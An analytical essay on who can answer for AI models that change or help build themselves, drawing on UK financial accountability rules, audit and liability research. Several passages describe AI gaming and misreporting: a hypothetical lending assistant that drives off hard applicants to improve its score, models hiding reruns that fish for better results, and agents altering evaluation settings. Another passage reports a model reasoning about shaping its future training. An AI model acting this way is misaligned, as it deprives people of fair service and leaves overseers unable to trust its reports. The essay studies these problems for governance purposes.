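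When staff change jobs, a company needs a handover as well as a log. UK rules already require banks to take reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information the job requires. An AI developer could do the same for each dataset and reward. The person leaving would write down its purpose, what has gone wrong with it and what nobody has tested, and the successor would sign to accept it. The signature would prove that the successor had been warned about, say, a reward that favours goblins, and so couldn't later plead ignorance. It wouldn't prove that the person leaving had mentioned everything. An engineer can check a predecessor's work by redoing the calculations, but repeating a training run that cost millions is impractical, so the successor would have to rerun the important tests instead.

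### The person who decided, or the person who ran the process?

One conclusion is that investigators should try harder to find the person who made the bad decision. Thompson thinks they could usually trace it much further than they do. Someone got around xAI's review in May, and someone approved OpenAI's update after hearing that it felt wrong. If regulators punished only the managers above them, a person who broke the rules could escape while a manager who had never heard of the change was punished. That manager would also be close to a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

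The other conclusion, which Thompson also supports, is to hold whoever ran the process responsible. Looking for the people who designed a faulty process raises the problem of many hands again, because there were many of them and some have left. Thompson's solution is to name overseers in advance, whose job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when a later disaster has many causes. The overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it.

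Thompson also insists that adding this duty to existing managers' job descriptions isn't enough. Organisations need new posts specifically for oversight, even though this means "creating more hands". That is awkward for the UK regulators, who rely on people like Marsh to answer for models along with everything else they run. Thompson's view fits better with naming someone to answer for the change process.

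The better target depends on how the harm happened. When someone hides a result or avoids a review, investigators should look for that person, and a good log will often be enough to find them. When harmless-looking changes combine to cause harm, there may be no such person. This will become more common as models change more often, since a training loop like Cursor's releases new versions without anyone deciding on each one. At Alder, nobody broke a rule in June. An investigator who traced every change would find a committee, a supplier, a product manager and a head of operations, each with a plausible reason. The investigator would still have to ask Marsh why nobody had tested the changes together.

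## Whether anyone can answer for a model that helps to change itself

An investigator at Alder could at least list the people behind June's changes, but there may be nobody to list for a *self-modifying model*. Such a model changes during use without a person starting each change, or it writes data, code or rewards that its developer then uses to train it or its successor. With such a model, Helen Marsh would have to answer for behaviour that no colleague or supplier had chosen.

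### Three ways a model can change itself

A model can change itself most directly by updating its weights while people use it. Cursor's training loop comes close to this in a commercial product, though each new copy must pass tests first. Models that retrain themselves without such tests are still mainly a subject of research. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model to write study notes on a passage and then train on them. It then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without access to it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

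An agent can also change itself without changing its weights, by rewriting its own instructions, memory or tools. Since September 2025, Anthropic has offered developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, edit and delete files that it can read in later sessions. Agents that rewrite their own program code are still mostly experimental. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent repeatedly modify its own code, and the agent's score on a set of software tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

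Customers have good reason to want a system that learns on the job. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. A lender would like an assistant that improved in the same way, but the assistant reading applications in March would differ somewhat from the one the lender tested in January.

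Finally, a model can help to make its successor, which is already normal in the industry. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, describes how agents turned examples of real work into training tasks for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenAI's goblins probably spread partly this way.

| What changes | Where companies use it | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, during use | In commercial products with tests before each new copy; otherwise mainly in research | Test results, since nobody can read the weights |
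| The agent's instructions, memory or tools | Memory is in commercial products; agents that rewrite their own code are mostly experimental | The new text or code, if someone takes the time to read it |
| A successor's data, code or rewards | Routine at leading developers | The successor, before its release |

When a model helps to make its successor, the named person has a definite release to approve or refuse. An agent that edits its own notes seems less dramatic, but there may never be a point at which anyone is asked to decide on its changes.

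### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine is responsible for its design, and the operator for using it properly. But a machine that learns gets some of its behaviour from its surroundings after it leaves the factory, so neither can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift that learns how to serve a building and one day leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses a meeting. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

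Suppose Marsh lets Alder's assistant keep notes on how to do its job better, and measures the assistant's progress by how rarely the underwriters correct it. In the sixth week the assistant writes itself a note to ask anyone with an irregular income for two more years of bank statements. Many of these applicants give up. Fewer difficult cases then reach the underwriters, so they make fewer corrections and Marsh's figures improve.

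Marsh never lost control, because she could have switched the assistant's memory off. She didn't know about the note because nobody looked, though it was in plain English and she could have had someone read it. The case still looks like Matthias's gap in one respect, since nobody at Alder wrote the note or wanted its effect. If the assistant had learned the same habit by changing its weights, there would have been no note to find, and Marsh could have discovered the habit only from its effects.

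Some philosophers reply to Matthias that a person can answer for choosing to run such a process. A drunk driver who can't control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible for the crash, because they chose to drink and then drive. This reasoning applies when the person could have foreseen roughly the kind of harm that occurred, which Thompson's test also requires. Marsh could have foreseen that a system rewarded for avoiding corrections might avoid difficult applicants, but hardly every odd behavior it might develop.

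The reply also supports blaming Marsh for the risk she took more than for what followed. She deserves little blame for a bad result if she started the process with good evidence and sensible limits, but if she was reckless, she deserves blame even when nothing happens. However, she makes a new decision each time she lets the process continue. When she leaves the memory on after the first complaint from an applicant who gave up, she knows more than she did at the start.

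Champagne and Tonkens (2015) offered another reply in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. They proposed that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree beforehand to answer for what an autonomous weapon does, even without having caused it. The person's consent makes the arrangement fairer, because they know the terms and can refuse the job. A named-person regime already does something close to this.

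Volunteering makes someone accountable, though, not blameworthy. Marsh can promise to explain what happened, compensate applicants and accept a penalty. That doesn't make her to blame for a note she never saw, just as paying for a broken window doesn't mean a parent threw the ball. If a company paid someone well to accept responsibility but gave them no power over the system, that person would be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they couldn't prevent.

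A third reply is that courts often hold people to account for faults they didn't know about. In English law, the keeper of a dangerous wild animal is generally liable for the damage it does, however careful the keeper was. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, over rat-contaminated food in one of its warehouses. Park had left sanitation to his staff, but the Court held him responsible because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so.

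The Park case is a limited precedent for learning machines. The FDA had written to Park about rats before the inspection that led to the charges, so he knew there was a problem, if not its exact extent. The Court also accepted that an executive could argue in defence that he had been powerless to prevent the violation. So the law can more easily hold people responsible for a particular fault they didn't know about than for one they couldn't control. Strict liability for a company goes further, but it doesn't give anyone the power to prevent the next accident.

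Matthias is right that there may be nobody to blame for a particular thing a learning system does. But somebody can answer for running it, as long as they can still direct the process, stop it, and trust what they learn about it.

### How much of the work people still direct

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

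Although Claude writes a share of the code, people at Anthropic still choose the goals and judge which results to trust. In one project, Claude agents investigated how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the question and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to the models Anthropic sells.

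OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. It reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If they had spent all their time checking the agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour that an agent ran. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

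The agents are improving, but unevenly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that by November they were completing 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That same month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

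Owen and Bye, also of Epoch AI, tested whether a model could independently make a real discovery about training. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), they gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to find a new training technique, then compared the results with a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique didn't help at all. Two newer models failed to match the human technique even though they seemed to remember the paper describing it.

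These results cover one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. But the results agree with *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which describes two case studies. In each, agents did all the engineering needed to investigate the central question of an unpublished paper, but the paper's own authors rejected the agents' results.

For now, people still make the important choices, so a named person at a developer can't claim that the AI made them. They could more plausibly claim that nobody could have checked all the work. Anthropic expects human review to slow down AI development if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. One of its employees described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position still has authority over the work, but would find it hard to explain that work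 to an investigator.

### When the model affects the evidence

A named person who can't read all the work has to rely on test scores, logs and summaries. This is true in any large organisation, but a model that helps to produce such evidence about itself can make the evidence less reliable in several ways.

The mildest is a flattering write-up. Both models in Epoch AI's test reran almost identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true figure. A supervisor who sees only the best run would approve a change that did nothing, so the record has to include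 every run.

Agents may also change the test itself, which is more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), some of the agents had changed evaluation settings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses this kind of tampering alongside reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. A lineage record could include the resulting score but not the change to the test.

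A model might also behave differently because it expects its behaviour to shape its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions could influence later versions, even in tests that never mentioned training. In their examples, the model seemed to believe the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But the same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them for later by behaving well during training.

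Højmark and Newman found this by reading what the model wrote while it worked, so the overseers could still see the reasoning. The model reasoned about training only occasionally, and doing so is not the same as deceiving anyone. Even so, the finding weakens the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use, which a person relies on when approving a release. OpenAI has had a related difficulty with one of its own models, whose reasoning about tests became so elaborate that staff struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

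Evidence can be unreliable even if no model is trying to influence it. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the code, most of which Claude now writes. The company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But engineers had written that code, and the reviewer might do worse on Claude's mistakes if it tends to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

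Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why with a simple formula. Let *b* be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on a given task, and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a mistake gets through is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

People usually calculate only the first part, by multiplying the two average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the builder and the checker tend to fail on the same tasks.

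Suppose one task in ten is hard. On hard tasks, the builder errs half the time and the checker misses half of the errors. On the other tasks, both rates are 5%. Each then has an average failure rate of 9.5%. Multiplying the averages gives about 9 undetected mistakes in 1,000 tasks, but the real number is about 27.

A company can measure this by planting mistakes from another source and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the builder's own. In the example, the ratio is three to one. Ghanem notes that buying the checker from a different company may not help much, because many models learn from the same public data. People who learned the same methods also make similar mistakes. Ghanem hypothesizes that models fail together when they build, defend and attack the same software, but nobody has yet measured this directly.

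### What a named person could still decide

A person can decide whether to let a model start modifying itself, even though nobody can approve every change it then makes. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence much more powerful ones, so whoever starts a training loop is responsible for more than the next release. The approval should expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, so that someone has to decide whether to continue and a new manager can't avoid responsibility by saying that the process was already running.

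The person can also decide what the system may alter. Ghanem suggests judging an action by its consequences, whether it can be reversed, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and whether an attacker might exploit it. Alder's assistant could safely keep notes on how different banks lay out their statements, because a mistake there would be easy to find and undo. It shouldn't be able to change what applicants have to send, because people who give up may never come back.

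The results need an independent check. For Alder, the best check may be a short conventional program that counts how many applicants of each type apply, give up and get a loan. It can't judge whether a summary is fair, but it doesn't share the language model's blind spots, and it would have shown that people with irregular incomes were disappearing. Human reviewers help too, though Ghanem warns that they stop being independent if they see the model's verdict before forming their own. Marsh could have an underwriter assess twenty applications a week without seeing the assistant's assessments.

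Last, the person can decide when to stop, preferably by writing down the triggers before starting. OpenAI showed that stopping is possible in July, when it shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its later experience suggests that a narrower stop may achieve less than it appears to. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week Astra's share of the computing power in the training work it analysed fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of that reduction, so a person who can stop one model also needs to know where its work will go.

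These four decisions specify what the person Mills calls the observer does. To make them, that person needs the company to provide the authority to refuse and evidence the model can't alter. A person with neither can't reasonably be held accountable for what the model becomes.

### Should some self-modification be illegal?

If nobody can meet those conditions for a particular system, one conclusion is that nobody should run it. Naming a person anyway would give the public false comfort, and making the company pay works only if it can afford the damages and money can put the harm right. A ban could be limited to cases in which nobody could detect a dangerous change in time to stop it, so it would not require giving up learning machines altogether, which Matthias thought unrealistic.

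Limits of this kind have some support, including in the EU's draft rules on medicines manufacturing, which regulators later began to reconsider. Anthropic has argued that the world needs a verifiable way to pause AI development before AI can build itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A government could want a way to pause without wanting to ban anything today. The ability to pause would matter most if progress were too fast for people to track, and the evaluators at METR already report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

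A broad ban on AI helping to build its successor would be hard to define and would outlaw the way leading companies now write software. Automation without human approval can also help when speed matters. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and repaired 68% of the ones they found. Requiring a person to approve each repair could leave real systems open to attack for longer.

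Two narrower prohibitions seem easier to defend. A system should never be able to change the tests, logs or stop controls that its named person relies on. This rule sacrifices little, since no customer benefits from a model that can change its own tests. If one mistake could kill people or cause other irreversible harm, companies also shouldn't let a model's weights update without a checkpoint. A developer that wanted an exception would have to show who could notice a bad change, how quickly, and what that person could do about it.

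## Whether naming a person changes behaviour

Helen Marsh could have the power to stop Alder's assistant and never use it. Supporters of named-person regimes expect her to be more careful because she answers for lending. Under such a regime, other people usually know her name, she has to sign something, and she risks a penalty. Any of these might change what she does, and researchers have studied them separately to some extent. Almost none of the research is about AI, so it is unclear whether the results hold for a model that changes every week.

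### Naming auditors and making them sign

The best evidence on names and signatures comes from auditing. When an accounting firm audits a company, one of the firm's partners leads the work. In the UK, that partner must sign the audit report in their own name for financial years starting on or after 6 April 2008. For earlier years, the firm's name was enough.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies' accounts before and after the signature requirement, looking for indirect signs of careful auditing. *Abnormal accruals* fell. These are the part of a company's profit that comes from accounting estimates and looks unusual for that kind of business. Companies also became less likely to only just reach a profit target, and auditors expressed reservations in more of their reports. Audit fees rose, which could mean that partners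 did more work or that they wanted more money for the risk.

The American rule is milder. Since 31 January 2017, accounting firms have had to name the lead partner of each public company's audit in a form that anyone can look up, but the partner doesn't have to sign the report personally. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) compared audits that the rule affected with several control groups and found little sign that the rule had changed their quality or price.

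Timing is a more likely explanation than a difference between the effects of signing and being named. The UK requirement arrived with the financial crisis, when auditors had good reason to be careful whether or not they signed. Carcello and Li also made comparisons with companies abroad, but the crisis didn't affect every country equally. And when the Netherlands began requiring partners' signatures in 2006, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement there.

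American partners may also have had little room to improve. Their clients, their firms and the regulator's inspectors already knew who they were, so only investors learned anything new from the form. Marsh is in a similar position, since everyone at Alder knows who runs lending. Publishing a name might achieve more at Alder's supplier, where no customer knows who to ask.

An audit partner also runs the whole job, while many people contribute to an update. Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, combined 78 studies that compared how hard people worked alone and in groups. People generally made less effort in groups, but the difference shrank or disappeared when someone could evaluate each person's contribution. Naming Marsh doesn't identify the product manager's contribution. Putting a name on every entry in the code history might do more to increase effort, though the product manager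 who shortened the summaries probably wasn't lazy. He or she didn't see what the underwriters would lose.

### The signature at the top of the form

For several years, a famous result suggested that signing could itself make people more honest. In an experiment by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012), people solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Of those who signed a declaration of honesty at the top of the form, 37% exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. Data from a car insurer seemed to confirm the effect. Customers who signed first reported driving about 10% further, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

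Signing first made no difference in later experiments. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a group that included all the original researchers, ran five new experiments with 4,559 people and then repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, showed that someone had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances, but these customers' mileages were spread evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that September.

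This research removes the best-known reason to think that signing has a moral effect of its own. It doesn't show that a signature is useless, because all of it concerned where people sign. The participants were also reporting on themselves, while someone who signs an update mostly relies on other people's work. If a signature improves Alder's updates, it will probably be because Marsh has to read the test report first, and a company can require that without a signature.

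### Bankers with more to lose

The clearest study of personal liability is about bankers' marriages in nineteenth-century New England. If a national bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and then owe as much again. The bank's managers held shares, so they were liable too. Traditionally, most of what a woman owned apart from land became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. New state laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose, depending on when they had married.

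Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to compare banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had the new protection borrowed more relative to their capital. They were more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing loans that borrowers weren't repaying. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression that began in 1873. The researchers found no evidence that the extra risk had brought more investment to the bankers' counties. Managers who married later were often younger, so the comparison depends on properly accounting for such differences.

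This is good evidence that people take fewer risks when their own money is at stake. But these bankers lost money automatically when their bank failed, whoever was at fault and without any investigation. They also knew their borrowers and chose their loans. Marsh would pay only if a regulator noticed a problem, traced it to her and proved that she had been careless. The study suggests that deferring part of her pay, and cutting it automatically if her lending goes wrong, might affect her more than a remote chance of a fine. She might then hold back good updates as well as bad ones.

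Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and finance chief of every American public company to certify its accounts. Executives who knowingly certify a false report face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If they do so wilfully, the maximum rises to $5 million and twenty years.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) examined how American companies manipulated their profits between 1987 and 2005. Manipulation through accounting estimates rose steadily until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, then fell sharply. But companies increasingly manipulated profits in other ways, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These tactics can harm the business, but executives who use them can still truthfully certify the accounts. Congress tightened the rules on auditors and internal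 controls at the same time, and the accounting scandals had frightened executives, so nobody can say how much certification contributed.

Research on share prices doesn't settle whether naming a person changes behaviour. In the summer of 2002 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) found that share prices rose when executives did so, while Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no meaningful reaction. Share prices reflect investors' opinions, which are weak evidence of what the executives did differently.

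Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. Several of his former finance chiefs admitted taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A certificate that depends on what the signer knew is hard to enforce in a large organisation. It would be even harder to enforce if the signer had approved thirty new versions of a model in one week.

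Manipulation moved after 2002, and something similar could happen at AI companies. If Marsh certifies that an update passed its accuracy tests, her team may improve accuracy by sending more of the difficult applicants to the underwriters or discouraging them from applying. Applicants could then be worse off even though her certificate was true.

### What firms say about the UK regime

The UK regulators have mostly evaluated the senior managers rules by asking people about them. In a 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) summarises 140 responses to a later discussion paper:

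| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The regime makes it easier to hold individuals to account | 89% | 2% |
| It has improved safety, soundness and conduct within firms | 71% | 8% |
| It has made it easier for firms to hold their own staff to account | 57% | 12% |

These figures combine survey answers with the FCA's reading of responses that didn't use the survey. They are opinions, mostly from organisations that work under the rules and have an incentive to please their regulator. Agreement is highest that the rules make it easier to hold people to account, which is close to their original purpose, and lower that they improve behaviour. Some respondents gave examples, such as non-executive directors who challenge managers more firmly because their own duties are clearer. A minority worried that senior managers would protect themselves and work in isolation from one another.

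Official language can make this evidence sound stronger than it is. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) states that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer. That fairly describes the responses, but nobody measured safety. The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2025), which represents consumers, told the FCA that it had always supported the idea of the regime but criticised the current version.

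Studies comparing similar firms inside and outside the regime are hard to find. The rules covered banks from 2016 but most other financial firms only from the end of 2019, so researchers could have checked whether complaints, redress payments or rule breaches fell faster at banks during those years. The comparison would have been rough, because banks differ from small brokers in many other ways and misconduct often takes years to come to light. Without such a study, there is no good way to separate the regime's effect from everything else that has made British banks more cautious since 2008.

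### How many people the regulators have punished

The regulators have punished few people. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* and Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reported figures that the consultancy Bovill obtained from the FCA. The FCA published its own count in 2025.

| Date | Investigations opened since 2016 | Investigations that had led to a fine |
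|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 34 | 1 |
| 2023 | 64 | 1 |
| July 2025 | 98 | 8 |

By July 2025, 22 of the 98 investigations were still open, and six of the eight people fined had also been banned. The total leaves out penalties that people could still appeal. It also covers more than senior managers, because the conduct rules apply to most staff in financial firms.

In answer to a freedom of information request, the FCA released figures for senior managers alone. Of 30 investigations that ended between the start of 2022 and the request in 2024, two led to a fine or public censure and 28 to no formal action. The FCA opened 24 new investigations in the same period. The law firm Ashurst saw "a big uptick" in the next set of figures, in which 7 of 45 new cases against individuals concerned senior managers, three of them chief executives. The FCA had opened only one such case earlier in 2024,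 compared with 11 in 2023.

The best-known completed cases against senior managers are these:

| Person and role | Outcome | Fine | Main failing | Time since the events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | May 2018 | £642,430 | Tried to identify a whistleblower | 2 years |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | April 2023 | £81,620 | Did too little to check a supplier | 5 years |
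| Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | January 2024 | £118,808 | Poor control of risky lending | About 4 years |
| Kristo Käärmann, chief executive of Wise | October 2024 | £350,000 | Didn't tell the FCA about a tax penalty | 3 years |
| Jes Staley again, after he had left Barclays | Mid-2025 | £1.1 million | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his ties to Jeffrey Epstein | Nearly 6 years |

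Only Abarca and Hunter were penalised for how they had run their part of a business. The other cases were about candour with the regulator or the treatment of a whistleblower. A more recent case is also about candour. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust, £99,600 for not telling it about actions that foreign authorities had taken, and the case has gone to a tribunal. These cases give managers much more reason to be open with the FCA than to test a model properly.

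A penalty deters someone only if they think it is likely enough, as the earlier sums about Marsh's bonus showed. The regime covers about 48,000 firms. If each had only one senior manager, eight new investigations a year would give the average manager a 1 in 6,000 chance of facing one each year. The chance is higher for someone whose bank has collapsed, but a lender that refuses too many people with irregular incomes may never attract attention. Several firms told the FCA that there had been too few cases and that the threat was weakening. The FCA replied that the regime is mainly a tool for everyday supervision, but agreed that deterrence required enforcement.

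A low count doesn't prove that the rules have failed, since a perfect deterrent would leave nobody to punish. Being investigated can also be a severe penalty. Respondents described its effect on people's careers and wellbeing, and the 28 senior managers whose cases ended without action were investigated too. Fear of an investigation may make others take more care, but investigations also harm people who did nothing wrong.

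The delays matter more for AI than for most of finance. According to HSF Kramer's *FCA enforcement an end of term report* (2025), the investigations that the FCA closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average, long enough for a model updated weekly to go through about 180 versions. The FCA's *Enforcement data* describes faster work since then, with ten operations reaching a public outcome within 16 months between July 2024 and March 2026, but 16 months still allows about 70 weekly versions. By then the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and the manager's successor will have learned nothing from the case that helps with the current model.

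### Wyelands Bank

Wyelands was a small British bank linked to GFG Alliance, the steel magnate Sanjeev Gupta's group of companies, and it lent the group far too much. The bank began winding down in March 2020 and later repaid its ordinary depositors. The PRA publicly censured it in 2023. According to The Independent's *Former boss of Gupta-linked Wyelands Bank fined £120,000*, the PRA said it would have fined the bank £8.5 million if the bank had not already been closing.

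The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) sets out the penalty for Iain Hunter, the bank's former chief executive, who paid £118,808 and undertook not to work in regulated finance again. His fine was only 1.4% of what the bank would have paid, but he did pay it. This is a practical argument for personal liability when a company is failing and a large corporate fine would only hurt its creditors.

Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of chief executive, risk officer and finance officer. JD Supra (2024) notes that the PRA still judged him separately in each capacity, and that responsibility for weak controls will rarely rest with one senior manager. The PRA also took account of his experience and of how closely he had been involved in negotiating the deals. Because of that involvement, it didn't have to work out who had made a risky decision. Marsh has no such connection to the line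 that shortened the summaries.

In April 2025 the PRA fined a second person, a non-executive director called Hambro, £72,000 for failing to make the inquiries he should have made. According to Comsure's *The PRA fines a NED*, the amount included a 300% increase for deterrence, so the PRA evidently thought the ordinary figure was too small to influence anyone. This case is more relevant to AI than Hunter's because a director who doesn't run the business can still be at fault for not asking questions, and a manager can ask questions about a model without knowing how it works. But the PRA imposed the fine five years after the bank began to close.

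### Does liability drive people away?

Company security chiefs have already faced the debate over personal liability. They protect systems that change constantly and that many people can break, and in recent years US authorities have taken legal action against two of them personally.

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data on 57 million riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. Prosecutors charged Sullivan but no other Uber executive, and a jury convicted him in October 2022 of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeal court upheld the conviction in 2025.

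The other case began in 2020, when Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that the American company SolarWinds sold for managing computer networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. These carried SolarWinds' valid digital signature, which proved where the software came from but not that anyone had checked it.

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown. It accused them of telling investors that the company's security was good while staff, including Brown, warned internally that it wasn't. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue its claims about a security statement on SolarWinds' website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, after Brown had spent two years as a defendant.

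Many security chiefs say these cases worry them. In a 2024 Proofpoint survey of 1,600 security chiefs, 66% were concerned about personal liability, and 72% said they wouldn't join a company that didn't insure its executives against it. In a BlackFog survey reported the same year, 70% of security leaders said stories about personal liability had worsened their opinion of the job. Both companies sell security products to worried security chiefs. Neither survey shows that anyone resigned, and demanding insurance is different from refusing the job.

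There is better evidence about company directors. India's Companies Act of 2013 increased the personal liability of independent directors. In *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors?*, Naaraayanan and Nielsen (2021) found that this made directors more likely to leave, especially from firms with a high risk of litigation. Those may be the firms that most need a good director. Independent directors work part-time for modest pay, so they give up less by leaving than a full-time manager like Marsh would.

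If the same thing happened in AI, experienced people might avoid the models that change fastest and can do the most damage. Companies could still fill the posts, perhaps with people who understood the risk less well. The UK regime hasn't had an obvious shortage of candidates, though approval figures don't show who chose not to apply. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) reports that the FCA approved 5,264 applications for senior roles in 2024–25 and the PRA approved 1,130.

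### Paperwork and silence

People who fear blame may also protect themselves with unnecessary work. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) compared elderly heart patients in American states that had reduced doctors' liability with patients in other states. The reforms cut hospital spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, without noticeably more deaths or complications. So at least some of the treatment had protected doctors without helping patients.

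Nobody has measured defensive work under the UK's senior managers rules so carefully. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents called the annual certificate for staff below senior managers a formality. Large firms described thousands of assessments a year with no clear benefit. They wanted the requirement abolished, so they had reason to complain, but the regulators seem to agree. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people. The FCA estimates that the package would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026).

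Certification happens once a year. If Alder required a similar form for each of its 48 updates a year, staff would soon start copying the previous one. A form that a program fills in from the test results would at least take up no staff time, and Marsh could use the time saved to investigate the cases that looked odd.

Silence about mistakes is a more serious side effect than paperwork. An update can harm people within hours, so the company needs the employee who notices a mistake to report it immediately. Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment for reporting their own errors until a 2001 law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Nørbjerg (2003), who worked in Danish air traffic control, recorded 980 reports in the year after the law, compared with 15 in the year before. Controllers very probably made more than 15 mistakes worth reporting in that earlier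 year. However, the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

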